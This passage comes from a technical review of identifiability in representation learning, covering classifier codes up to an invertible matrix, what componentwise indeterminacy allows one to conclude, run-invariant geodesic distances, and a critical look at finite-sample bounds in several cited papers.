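Write this equation for $d$ labels and collect the differences as columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. If both are invertible, then

$$g'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top g(x),$$

so one code is an invertible matrix times the other. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on $L$ and $L'$ the diversity condition. It takes at least $d + 1$ labels. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a code of a few thousand components has enough, but a classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 components doesn't.

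No further argument can reduce the matrix to a permutation, because every invertible matrix $B$ gives an alternative with the same predictions. Replacing $g(x)$ by $B\,g(x)$ and each $w_y$ by $(B^\top)^{-1} w_y$ leaves every product $w_y^\top g(x)$ unchanged. Linear ICA can exclude such a matrix because it assumes independent latent variables, but a predictor makes no assumption about how the components of $g(x)$ are distributed. Time-contrastive learning also trains a classifier of this form, which determines the representation only up to an invertible matrix, and it needs its model of the latent variables to narrow this further.

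The theorem also concerns only statistical identifiability, so it doesn't connect a code to anything that generated the text or images. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses this limitation and tries to overcome it for classifiers, which requires assuming a generating process.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows codes of different lengths. Suppose a code has three components, but all the differences $w_y - w_0$ lie in a plane. The part of the code perpendicular to this plane never affects a prediction, so it could be any function of the text, including a complicated nonlinear one. The paper shows how to project out the parts of the codes and label vectors that don't affect the predictions. An invertible linear map then links what remains, even if the other network's code has only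 two components.

They use this result to study linear properties of language models, such as whether a flat boundary separates the codes of English texts from those of other texts. Under suitable conditions, such a property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none. The proof assumes that the models make exactly equal predictions, which two separately trained language models don't.

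### What the assumptions leave undetermined and whether data can test them

If no model that satisfies an assumption fits the data, the assumption is wrong. A good fit is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a process that violates the assumption may produce the same data.

| Assumption | What the data leave undetermined | Can data test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural sparsity, without cancellation | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable | Partly. One can inspect the fitted Jacobian, but a dense process may have an equally good sparse description |
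| Sufficiently diverse influences | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable | Partly. One can inspect the fitted Jacobian, but training itself pushes it towards diversity |
| Perpendicular influences (independent mechanism analysis) | Unknown in general; the Darmois solutions are excluded | Partly. A poor fit counts against it |
| Conformal mixing function, independent non-Gaussian latent variables | Order, signs, a shift and a common scale | Partly. The class is narrow, so a poor fit is likely if the assumption is wrong |
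| Volume-preserving mixing function | Nonlinear mixtures of the latent variables | A test would not help, since the assumption is insufficient |
| Gaussian-mixture prior, injective piecewise-affine mixing function | An affine map, or order, scale and shift if the variances differ suitably between clusters | Hardly. These models can approximate any distribution |
| Independent latent processes with non-Gaussian dependence over time or space | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable | Partly. One can measure the dependence over time and test whether the fitted processes are independent |
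| Predictor of the form above, with diverse labels | An invertible matrix between two trained codes | Yes. One can compute the rank of the label vectors and compare the predictions |

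## What permutation and componentwise indeterminacy allow a reader to say

Several of the proofs so far end with the same guarantee: the code matches the latent variables up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. To see what that is worth in practice, take a bead, a mug and a vase that differ in size and brightness. Two training runs on the same pictures give these codes:

| Object | Size | Brightness | Code in run A | Code in run B |
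|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bead | 1 | 4 | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) |
| Mug | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 8) |
| Vase | 3 | 2 | (3, 2) | (−2, 27) |

Run A happens to return the true values. Run B returns minus the brightness, then the cube of the size. Both codes satisfy the guarantee, because each component depends on exactly one latent variable through an invertible function. They also fit the pictures equally well, so an analyst with only one of the codes can't tell how it relates to the true values.

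Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose a test for any use of a code: two models that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same conclusion. In the example, a conclusion that differs between run A and run B fails the test.

### What the two runs agree on

A reader can tell from either run which objects share a value, because an invertible function gives the same output for two objects exactly when their input values are the same. Suppose a bowl has size 2 and brightness 3. Its code is (2, 3) in run A and (−3, 8) in run B, and in each run it matches the mug's code in exactly one component.

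The order of the objects is also preserved, up to reversal, if the componentwise functions are continuous, because a continuous invertible function on an interval either always rises or always falls. Both runs order the objects by size as bead, mug, vase. Run A orders them by brightness as mug, vase, bead, and run B reverses that order. An analyst can therefore say that the vase lies between the mug and the bead in some respect, but not which end of the scale is brighter.

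If two latent variables are independent, functions applied to each separately are independent too, and the converse holds if the functions are invertible. Xi and Bloem-Reddy apply this to a method for finding out which of two observed variables causes the other. It fits a model with independent latent variables and tests whether an observed variable is independent of a component. A componentwise warp cannot change the answer, but the test has to detect dependence of any form, because a warp can change the ordinary correlation. Among the three objects, the ordinary correlation between the two components is −0.65 in run A and 0.44 in run B, so it differs in strength as well as sign. The rank correlation is −0.5 in one run and 0.5 in the other, so it differs only in sign.

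Something similar holds for the relation between a component and a label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it satisfies

$$I\big(h_i(z_i);\, y\big) = I(z_i;\, y)$$

for any invertible $h_i$. If a label marks the vase as the only breakable object, its correlation with size is 0.87 in run A and 0.97 in run B, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits in both. (It equals the whole uncertainty about the label here, because no two objects have the same size.)

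Rules that apply a threshold to one component also carry over to another run if they are refitted. In run A, "first component above 2.5" picks out the vase. A decision tree trained on run B finds a threshold on the second component, perhaps 17.5, halfway between the mug and the vase. The two rules sort these three objects identically, but they can differ on new ones. An object of size 2.55 is above the first threshold, but its cube, about 16.6, is below the second.

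### What changes from run to run

Even the simplest rule fails in run B unless the reader refits it. No object in that run has a first component above 2.5, because that component now encodes brightness with its sign reversed.

Spacing changes as well. The three sizes are evenly spaced in run A, while the gaps in run B are 7 and 19. The mug has exactly the average size in run A and is well below average in run B. Distances and angles between codes depend on this spacing, so they change too:

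| Pair | Euclidean distance, A | Euclidean distance, B | Cosine similarity, A | Cosine similarity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bead and mug | 3.16 | 7.62 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Bead and vase | 2.83 | 26.08 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Mug and vase | 1.41 | 19.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By either measure, the bead most resembles the vase in run A and the mug in run B. Rescaling each component to variance 1 reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The distance between the mug and the vase becomes 1.46 in run A and 1.91 in run B.

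*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary even in linear models. Some recommender systems learn one vector per user and one per product and predict from their dot products. Multiplying a component by 10 in all the user vectors and dividing it by 10 in all the product vectors leaves every dot product the same but changes the cosines between users. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective and argues that this freedom disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1. Normalising the codes of runs A and B after training would not help, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

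People often explore a trained model by decoding points on a straight line between two codes. In run A, the code halfway between the bead and the vase is (2, 3), which decodes to size 2 and brightness 3. The halfway code in run B is (−3, 14), which decodes to the same brightness but a size of about 2.41.

Averaging the codes over several runs is worse than using any single run, because the average can be entangled even when each run's code is disentangled. The averages of runs A and B are (−1.5, 2.5) for the bead, (0.5, 4.5) for the mug and (0.5, 14.5) for the vase. The mug and the vase now have the same first component, although they differ in both size and brightness, because that component is now half the difference between size and brightness.

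### Names, and what it costs to attach them

The names "size" and "brightness" were supplied by the example, not by the theorem. The theorem guarantees that the second component of run B depends on a single latent variable, but it doesn't determine which one, or whether people have a word for it. If the decoded object grows when an analyst varies the component, the variable could be the object's size or its distance from the camera. Choosing between these names requires information from outside the model.

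**Matching one run to another** requires the least information. If both runs have encoded the same objects, a reader can compute a score for every pair of components, such as the absolute rank correlation. Here size scores 1 with the second component of run B and 0.5 with the first, while brightness scores 1 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The best one-to-one pairing swaps the components, for a total score of 2, compared with 1 if they are left in order.

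Finding the pairing with the highest total score is called the assignment problem. Taking the best remaining pair each time can miss it. For example, if one component scores 0.9 and 0.8 with two candidates, and another scores 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two, taking the 0.9 first forces the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.65. Trying every pairing is impractical for 20 components, which have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ permutations. The Hungarian algorithm uses a table in which higher scores become lower entries, and subtracts constants from whole rows and columns. This changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. The algorithm continues until it can form a complete pairing from zero entries, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of components. It returns a pairing even for two unrelated codes, so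 the reader still has to check the scores.

After matching, a negative correlation shows that the brightness component needs flipping, and a fitted curve (here a cube root) puts the sizes on run A's scale. This makes the runs comparable but does not establish what any component represents. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, makes this point for codes that differ by a rotation: paired samples fix the codes relative to each other, but a rotation common to all of them remains undetermined however many pairs there are.

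Li also matches components without paired objects, by comparing the shapes of their distributions, such as their skewness. In simulations, this method always found the right order when the shapes differed, and did no better than chance when they were the same. But it works only if the components' order, sign and scale are all that is unknown. Cubing a component changes the shape of its distribution, so the method can't be trusted for runs like A and B.

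**Labelled examples** can supply the names. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, predict each labelled concept from all the components at once, with a penalty that pushes a component's coefficients to zero together. The sizes of the remaining coefficients serve as the scores in an assignment problem. If $d$ is the number of components, $p$ the number of coefficients per component, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the label noise and $E$ the tolerated error in the coefficients, they prove that

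$$n \;\ge\; \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\big(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\big)}{E^2}$$

labelled examples are enough with probability $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ grows as the allowed correlation between components rises. For instance, let there be ten components with pairwise correlations of at most 0.036, so that $c \approx 4.4$. Let each concept be a linear function of one component with coefficient 1, and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1. Identifying the right order with 95% probability then takes about 2,500 labelled examples. A hundred components would need only about 3,500, because $d$ enters through a logarithm.

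In their experiments, far fewer labels were often enough. On simulated time series with ten latent variables, it took only 20 labelled examples to match essentially all the components of a model designed for such data. For an iVAE trained on the same series, the linear version of their method still mismatched 20% of the components with 100 examples and 2% with 1,000. With 10,000 it made no mistakes, but the matched components still explained only 28% of the variance of their latent variables, because labels improve only the matching, not the components themselves.

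The labels needed to fix the scale depend on the theorem. If the componentwise function is affine, as in the iVAE case with Gaussian means and variances that both change, two exact labels determine its zero point, unit and direction. If it may be any continuous invertible function, labels determine its exact value only at the labelled codes. For example, if the codes 1 and 27 correspond to sizes 1 and 3, the analyst knows only that the code 8 corresponds to a size between 1 and 3.

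**Interventions** identify components by deliberately changing a variable instead of using labels. If someone dims the bead and only the first component of run B moves, that component carries brightness. If the component rises as the bead dims, its sign is reversed. Repeating this with known amounts of dimming reveals the component's scale. The experimenter needs access to the process that generates the data and a way to change one variable without disturbing the others. The second requirement is often harder to meet.

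Knowing which variables each intervention changed also matters. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) proves that $d$ perturbations, each changing a single variable, are enough to recover $d$ latent variables up to order, scale and shift. If each perturbation changes a block of $p$ variables, $p \times d$ perturbations are enough. The order remains unknown because the theorem doesn't assume that the analyst knows which variables each perturbation changes.

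Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a way to make a code repeatable without labels or interventions. In an iVAE, one can freeze the priors for enough values of the auxiliary variable, either from the start or partway through training, and publish them with the results. Under their conditions on the priors, every later model that fits the data with those priors gives the same code, including order and sign. This resolves the ambiguity by convention, but a reader still can't tell from it what the components represent.

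### When only a matrix or a group is known

Some theorems leave a linear indeterminacy instead. Suppose run C returns size plus brightness, then size minus brightness. The codes are (5, −3) for the bead, (3, 1) for the mug and (5, 1) for the vase. The bead and the vase agree in the first component, and the mug and the vase agree in the second, although no two objects have the same size or the same brightness. A single component of this code therefore can't be read as size or brightness.

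A linear probe (a linear predictor trained on a code) still works, because its weights can compensate for the matrix. In run C, half the sum of the two components gives the sizes 1, 2 and 3 exactly. This holds for probes without a penalty on their weights. The size probe has weights (1, 0) in run A and (0.5, 0.5) in run C, so a penalty on large weights or on the number of nonzero weights differs between the two codes.

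Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer of a trained digit classifier and undid it in the next layer. The predictions did not change, but the cosine similarities between images changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members) of 0.72. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, but for sets of ten it means that one or two neighbours changed.

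A linear indeterminacy preserves straight lines and midpoints. In run C, the midpoint between the codes for the bead and the vase is (5, −1), which decodes to size 2 and brightness 3, just as the midpoint in run A does. So a code like C is better for interpolation than a code like B, but useless for reading components. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA can turn a code like C into one that is good for both interpolation and reading components. Nelson and colleagues prove that this step still works when codes agree only approximately up to a matrix, and that the remaining error shrinks as the original error does.

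Under a block indeterminacy, a reader can interpret a group of components only as a whole. Suppose the objects also differ in position, and a theorem guarantees that a group of two components encodes only size and brightness. Two objects then have the same pair of values exactly when they agree in both size and brightness. A flexible classifier trained on the pair can use all the information about size and brightness but none about position. A linear probe may fail, because the mixing within the group can be nonlinear.

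| Use of the code | Order and componentwise functions unknown | Matrix unknown | Mixing within a group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking objects by one component | Yes, up to reversal | No | No |
| Fitting a linear probe for one latent variable | Only if the warp is affine | Yes | Not in general |
| Fitting a flexible predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpolating along a straight line | No | Yes | No |
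| Comparing Euclidean distances | No | No | No |

### Distances that do not depend on the run

There is another way to measure distance that gives the same answer in every run. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, measure how much the decoded data change along a path between two codes, instead of measuring the path in latent space. For a path $\gamma(t)$ and a decoder $f$ with Jacobian $J_f$, the length is

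$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big\|J_f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\big\|\,dt,$$

and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path, or geodesic. If $h$ links two equally good models, then $f = f' \circ h$, so the paths $\gamma$ and $h(\gamma)$ decode to the same sequence of pictures. They have the same length, and the two models therefore agree on the shortest one.

To check this on the example, suppose an instrument records size and brightness directly. In run B, a small step in the second component at the value $y$ then changes the recorded size by $\tfrac13 y^{-2/3}$ times the step. That factor is 1/12 at the mug and 1/27 at the vase. Adding up these changes from $y = 1$ to $y = 27$ gives $27^{1/3} - 1 = 2$, the true difference in size between the bead and the vase. Their brightness also differs by 2, so the distance between them is 2.83 in both runs.

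The proof requires a bounded latent space and smooth, injective decoders with full-rank Jacobians and the same image. It does not require labels or independent latent variables, so these distances stay the same even under the spiral map that prevents an ordinary VAE from being identifiable. Angles and volumes measured in the same way do too. Syrota and colleagues also prove that Euclidean distances between codes are guaranteed to stay the same only if the surface on which the noiseless data lie is flat, like a sheet of paper that can be rolled up but not stretched.

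They trained 30 models from different random starts and compared the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images, once on handwritten digits with an injective decoder and once on faces with an ordinary VAE. Relative to their averages, the geodesic distances varied less between runs in both cases. (They took this claim as the null hypothesis of their test, so the reported p-value of 1.00 is not evidence by itself. The t-statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 are.)

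A drawback is that someone must choose how to measure distance between observations. If the instrument records size in millimetres instead of centimetres, the bead's nearest neighbour changes from the vase to the mug. Syrota and colleagues answer that most data come with units, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. That helps less with photographs, where the obvious choice is the difference between pixel values. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that distances in latent space have the same weaknesses as the measure chosen for the data. Each distance also requires its own optimisation and doesn't show in what respect two objects differ.

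An analyst can use such distances to match two models without a record of which codes belong to the same object. The bead, the mug and the vase form a triangle with sides 3.16, 2.83 and 1.41 in both runs. The bead is the corner where the two longest sides meet, so the analyst can find it in either run without labels. If two sides were equal, two matchings would fit equally well. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove more generally that distances and the distribution of the data determine the match if and only if no rearrangement of the data surface, apart from leaving every point in place, preserves both. Almost all distributions satisfy this condition, but researchers can violate it by choosing regular stimuli, such as evenly spaced colours. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, reduced catastrophic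 matching failures from 75% to 2% by choosing a less symmetric set of nine colours.

### Where the ambiguity does harm

Khemakhem and colleagues remark that componentwise transformations "may be inconsequential in many applications". They are right about applications that refit whatever takes the code as input, or that rely only on ranks or independence.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a recovered component can replace the true variable in a causal analysis. It can if the variable is a confounder, which influences both the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for size means comparing objects of the same size, and objects with the same cubed size meet that condition. Several confounders may even stay mixed with each other. The adjustment must be flexible, though, because a regression that is linear in the cubed size may remove the wrong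 amount of confounding.

If the treatment or the outcome is a recovered component, the average effect of one on the other is not identifiable. Suppose two treated objects both have size 2.2, and two untreated ones have sizes 1 and 3. In run A the treated objects are larger on average, 2.2 against 2. In run B the averages are about 10.6 and 14, so the treatment appears to make objects smaller. A larger value means a larger object in both runs, so the sign ambiguity does not cause this reversal. An analyst could use a rank test, which gives the same result in both runs, or measure size directly, which Yao and colleagues consider necessary for the average effect itself.

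Using a single trained encoder without retraining it prevents some of these problems. The components keep their order and signs, so a threshold set on one of them continues to work. But a biologist who clusters cells by Euclidean distances in that code is still relying on a spacing that the data did not determine, and has no second run to reveal this.

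## Theory for finite samples and slightly wrong assumptions

The identifiability theorems require two distributions of observations to match exactly, which no trained network achieves. They don't show that a small error in the fit causes only a small error in the code. That is a separate claim about continuity and needs its own proof.

### Nearly equal predictions from different codes

Classifiers are a simple case in which continuity fails. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two classifiers make identical predictions and their labels are diverse enough, their codes differ only by an invertible matrix. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that if the predictions are only nearly identical, as measured by KL divergence, the codes may not be even approximately related in this way.

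Their construction swaps labels around. Suppose two classifiers sort pictures into beads, bowls, mugs and vases, using a code with two components:

| Object | Code in classifier 1 | Code in classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bead | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bowl | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Mug | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Vase | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Let each label's vector be $\rho$ times the code of its object. No matrix turns the first code into the second, because a matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place also leaves (−1, 0) in place, and the mug has moved. The best linear fit explains only half of the variance. Now let $\rho$ grow:

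| $\rho$ | Probability of the right label | KL divergence between the classifiers | Variance explained by the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 50% |

The two classifiers' predictions converge, but their codes stay as different as before. Their training losses are equal at every $\rho$ and fall towards zero. So two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even when no matrix maps one's codes to the other's.

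The classifiers disagree only about labels to which both assign almost no probability. For a bead, the first classifier rates "mug" as far less likely than "bowl", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence weights each disagreement by the label's probability, so this one adds almost nothing to it, but these tiny probabilities determine which codes lie opposite each other. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, in which unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. Ordinary training does not minimise this distance, but if two models are within $\epsilon$ in it, the dissimilarity of their codes (after allowing for a matrix) is at most $2d\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of components.

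Nielsen and colleagues also found this outside the construction, in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had similar accuracy but substantially different codes, apparently for the same reason. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer under the new distance and had more similar codes. Large models may therefore have more similar codes than the worst case suggests, but the exact theorem does not explain why.

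### From a finite sample to a nearly separated code

Lyu and Fu gave the first finite-sample analysis of how well generalised contrastive learning recovers latent variables. This method trains a network to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the number of latent variables. As before, $y$ is the code, and $z = v(y)$ expresses the latent variables as functions of it. The exact proof equates the learned score with a difference of log-densities, differentiates the equation, and solves a linear system. The finite-sample proof follows the same steps but tracks the error in each.

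It starts with the score. The logistic loss is curved, so a score $\hat r$ with a nearly optimal loss must be close to the ideal score $r^*$ on average:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{(1+e^{\alpha})^2}{e^{\alpha}}\left(2\mathfrak R_N + \nu + 5c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the size of the scores, $c = \log(1+e^\alpha)$, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well networks of the chosen size can fit random labels on $N$ examples, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The approximation error $\nu$ is how much higher the loss of the best such network is than that of the ideal score, and more data do not reduce it. The bound assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the sample.

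The next step needs derivatives, and a small error can have large derivatives: $0.01\sin(1000y)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Lyu and Fu therefore estimate the mixed second derivative from the score error at four nearby points, the corners of a small square. If the square is too small, dividing by its area magnifies the error. If it is too large, the four points no longer approximate a derivative. The best compromise leaves an error proportional to the square root of the typical score error, provided that the fourth derivatives of the score error are bounded. (The ReLU networks in their simulations don't have such derivatives.)

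The last step solves the linear system from the exact proof, with small errors in place of zeros on one side. The coefficients measure how differently the auxiliary variable affects the latent variables. If the variability condition barely holds, the smallest singular value of the coefficient matrix is close to zero, so solving the system magnifies the errors.

The theorem then bounds the vector of cross-derivatives for each pair of components $j$ and $k$:

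$$\gamma_{jk} = \left(\frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial^2 v_d}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}\right).$$

If these vectors are zero for every pair, the components contribute additively to each latent variable. Lyu and Fu incorrectly argue that each latent variable must then depend on a single component. For example, let $z_1 = y_1 + y_2$ and $z_2 = y_1 - y_2$. The map is invertible and both cross-derivatives are zero everywhere, but each latent variable depends on both components.

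The proof in their appendix does exclude this case, because it bounds a longer vector that also contains the products

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k}.$$

This product is 1 for $y_1 + y_2$, so the code cannot pass once the bound is below 1. The argument therefore proves more than the theorem states.

It still bounds only an average over the data. A code could equal the latent variables near the origin and a 90-degree rotation of them far away, with very few observations in between. The products and cross-derivatives are zero in both regions, so their average can be tiny. Yet the first component represents one latent variable near the origin and another far away. The exact theorem rules this out because it requires zeros everywhere.

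The bound also shrinks very slowly. The mean squared error of the score falls as $N^{-1/2}$, its square root as $N^{-1/4}$, and the derivative estimate as $N^{-1/8}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as much data, and beyond some point the approximation error prevents further improvement. The factor multiplying the rate for the squared score error is roughly $e^{\alpha}$, or about 22,000 when $\alpha = 10$, and $\alpha$ grows with the permitted size of the network's weights. This is an upper bound, so actual recovery may be much better, but it can't be used to choose a sample size.

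A larger network reduces $\nu$ and increases $\mathfrak R_N$, so an intermediate network size should work best for a given sample. Lyu and Fu tested this with two latent variables, five time segments and hidden layers of 4 to 512 units. The mutual information between components and latent variables rose up to 64 units and then declined. When they used a second recording of the same scene as the auxiliary variable, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 with 10,000, which fits the expectation that more data can support a larger network. These two sample sizes are too close to test the rate, because doubling the data reduces $N^{-1/8}$ by only 8%.

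They also trained codes on brain recordings and used them to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The errors fell as width increased to 128 units, then rose. The true latent variables of the recordings are unknown, so this shows the trade-off for prediction but not for recovering those variables.

### A proposed formula for the sample size

A much more favourable rate appears in work by Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. According to its main theorem, the required number of observations is, up to a constant factor,

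$$N \;\asymp\; \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\Delta}.$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is one minus the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which averages the absolute correlations between latent variables and their matched components. As before, $d$ is the number of latent variables and $\delta$ the accepted probability of failure. The diversity $\Delta$ is the smallest KL divergence between the distributions of the latent variables at two values of the auxiliary variable. With ten latent variables, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the formula gives about 1,300 times an unknown constant. Halving the error takes four times as many observations, so the error should fall as $1/\sqrt N$.

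The proof does not establish this rate. It bounds the excess loss $E$, meaning the loss of the trained network minus the lowest loss that any network in the class could reach, and then argues that $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{E/\Delta}$. The inequality for the excess loss is

$$E \;\le\; 2C_0\sqrt{\frac dN} + \sqrt{\frac{C_\ell E}{N}} + \frac{M\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

with constants $C_0$, $C_\ell$ and $M$. Jiang concludes that $E$ falls as $d/N$. But the first term falls only as $\sqrt{d/N}$, and nothing in the argument removes it. With ten latent variables and 10,000 observations, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 0.03 and $d/N$ is 0.001. The argument as written supports an error that falls as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it would take 16 times as much data.

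The step from loss to recovery assumes that the loss rises at a rate of at least $\Delta$ in every direction away from the correct code. This assumption fails for Gaussian latent variables when only their means change, because the rotation problem remains however large $\Delta$ is. The lower bound, which is supposed to show that no method can do better, uses this kind of data. It also requires the analyst to find the sign of every mean, although the MCC takes absolute values and so ignores signs.

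The paper's own training runs do not show the predicted rate either. Jiang used ten latent variables, five values of the auxiliary variable and between 500 and 10,000 observations, a range over which an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ would shrink by a factor of about 4.5. In the first six training configurations, the error grew with the sample size, as $N^{0.036}$ to $N^{0.080}$. The best of the nine later ones had an exponent of −0.0014, where the theory predicts −0.5, so twenty times as much data reduced the error by only 0.4%. This result is indistinguishable from no improvement, because the fitted curve explains 0.5% of the variation in the errors and the configuration was the best of fifteen. Jiang is too generous in describing it as confirming the direction of the theory.

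The proposed explanation is that the theorem describes the network with the lowest possible loss, and gradient descent fails to find it. To support this, Jiang started some runs near the true solution. Their error fell with sample size, from 0.576 to 0.513, but the exponent was only about −0.04. More importantly, these runs should have started with errors near zero, yet they ended with errors above 0.5, so training moved them away from the correct code. Longer training also increased the error. With 5,000 observations, it rose from 0.53 after 1,000 iterations to 0.65 after 20,000. If the only obstacle were finding the minimum, a better start and more training should both have helped.

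A simpler explanation is that the correct code was not the unique minimum. For ten latent variables, the theorem behind generalised contrastive learning requires 21 values of the auxiliary variable, and these runs had five. The model may therefore not have been identifiable, so the gap is weak evidence about how fast an identifiable model learns.

Two other experiments in the paper appear to confirm the formula almost perfectly. Jiang reports that reaching an error of 0.10 took exactly 500 observations per latent variable in one, and a number of observations nearly inversely proportional to $\Delta$ in the other. These results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper's experiments. According to them, ten latent variables with $\Delta = 1$ should need 5,000 observations for an error of 0.10, but the runs of different lengths used the same setting and had errors of 0.53 to 0.65. Searching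 for the sample size that reaches a target error also makes sense only if the error falls as the sample grows. Until someone resolves this conflict, the recommended rule of $500d/\Delta$ observations is not a safe basis for planning a study.

### Few environments and a linear mixture

Convincing rates exist for linear mixing. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies observations $x = Bz$, where $B$ is an unknown matrix and the latent variables may cause one another. The data come from several environments. In each environment, an intervention holds some of the latent variables fixed, but the analyst does not know which ones.

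A latent variable that is held fixed contributes nothing to the covariance of the observations. Suppose there are three latent variables, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, whose directions in the data are the columns $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ of $B$. If an intervention fixes $z_1$, the observations vary only within the plane spanned by $b_2$ and $b_3$. If another fixes $z_2$, they vary only within the plane spanned by $b_1$ and $b_3$. The two planes meet in a line along $b_3$, which gives the direction of $z_3$. This requires only covariances, so the method also works for Gaussian variables.

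Interventions on several variables at once make it possible to use few environments. The requirement is that for any two latent variables, some environment fixes the first and not the second, and another does the reverse. Ten environments can achieve this for 252 latent variables if each variable is fixed in a different set of five. In general the number of environments need only grow as the logarithm of $d$, whereas interventions on single variables require a number proportional to $d$. (Recovering the causal graph among the latent variables also requires data in which their noise variances change by different ratios.)

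With finite data, estimated planes almost never meet exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the projections onto them and count the eigenvalues that lie close enough to 1. They prove that, with high probability and up to the order of the columns,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big\|\hat B - BD\big\|_F \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pN)}{N}},$$

where $D$ rescales the columns, $p$ is the number of measurements and $r$ is the largest number of latent variables left free in any environment. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as much data. An earlier analysis by Acartürk and colleagues, for single-variable interventions, had a rate of $N^{-1/4}$.

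The result needs observations without added noise, interventions that remove all variation in their targets, and columns of $B$ that are not too close to parallel. It also needs linear mixing, because under a curved mixing function the free variables would trace out a curved surface, which a covariance matrix could not isolate. For gene data, the method suits experiments that switch off several genes at a time, but only if expression responds linearly to the underlying processes.

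### Assumptions that fail when they are slightly wrong

More data cannot correct a wrong assumption. A theorem is useful in practice only if its conclusion roughly holds when its assumptions roughly hold. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some theorems do not have this property.

A power series can represent an analytic function, and the function's values on any tiny interval determine it everywhere. A smooth function has derivatives of every order, but its values on an interval barely constrain it elsewhere. No realistic measurement could tell whether a process is analytic or merely smooth, so a conclusion that depends on the difference is unreliable.

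Some classes of mixing functions, such as piecewise-affine functions and polynomials, can approximate every continuous injective function. If the latent variables are identifiable within such a class but not outside it, some functions in the class come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit with the wrong latent variables. The ReLU approximations of the spiral map are one example.

Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrate it with a VAE. They drew two Gaussian latent variables and mixed them with a piecewise-affine approximation of a map like the spiral $m$, so the observations had almost the same distribution as the latent variables. In theory, the latent variables are still identifiable up to a linear map, by the result of Kivva and colleagues. The VAE started from the correct solution, with the true mixing function as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training still moved the VAE away from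 this solution, and the final code was a rotation or reflection of the observations, which is not a linear function of the latent variables. The difference in fit between the true model and the simple one was too small to outweigh the VAE's bias toward simple functions.

### Mixing functions that are close to isometric

Local isometries, which preserve small distances, behave better. To measure how far a mixing function is from this class, Buchholz and Schölkopf compare its Jacobian at every latent value with the nearest rotation. When there are as many measurements as latent variables, the distance $\Theta$ is

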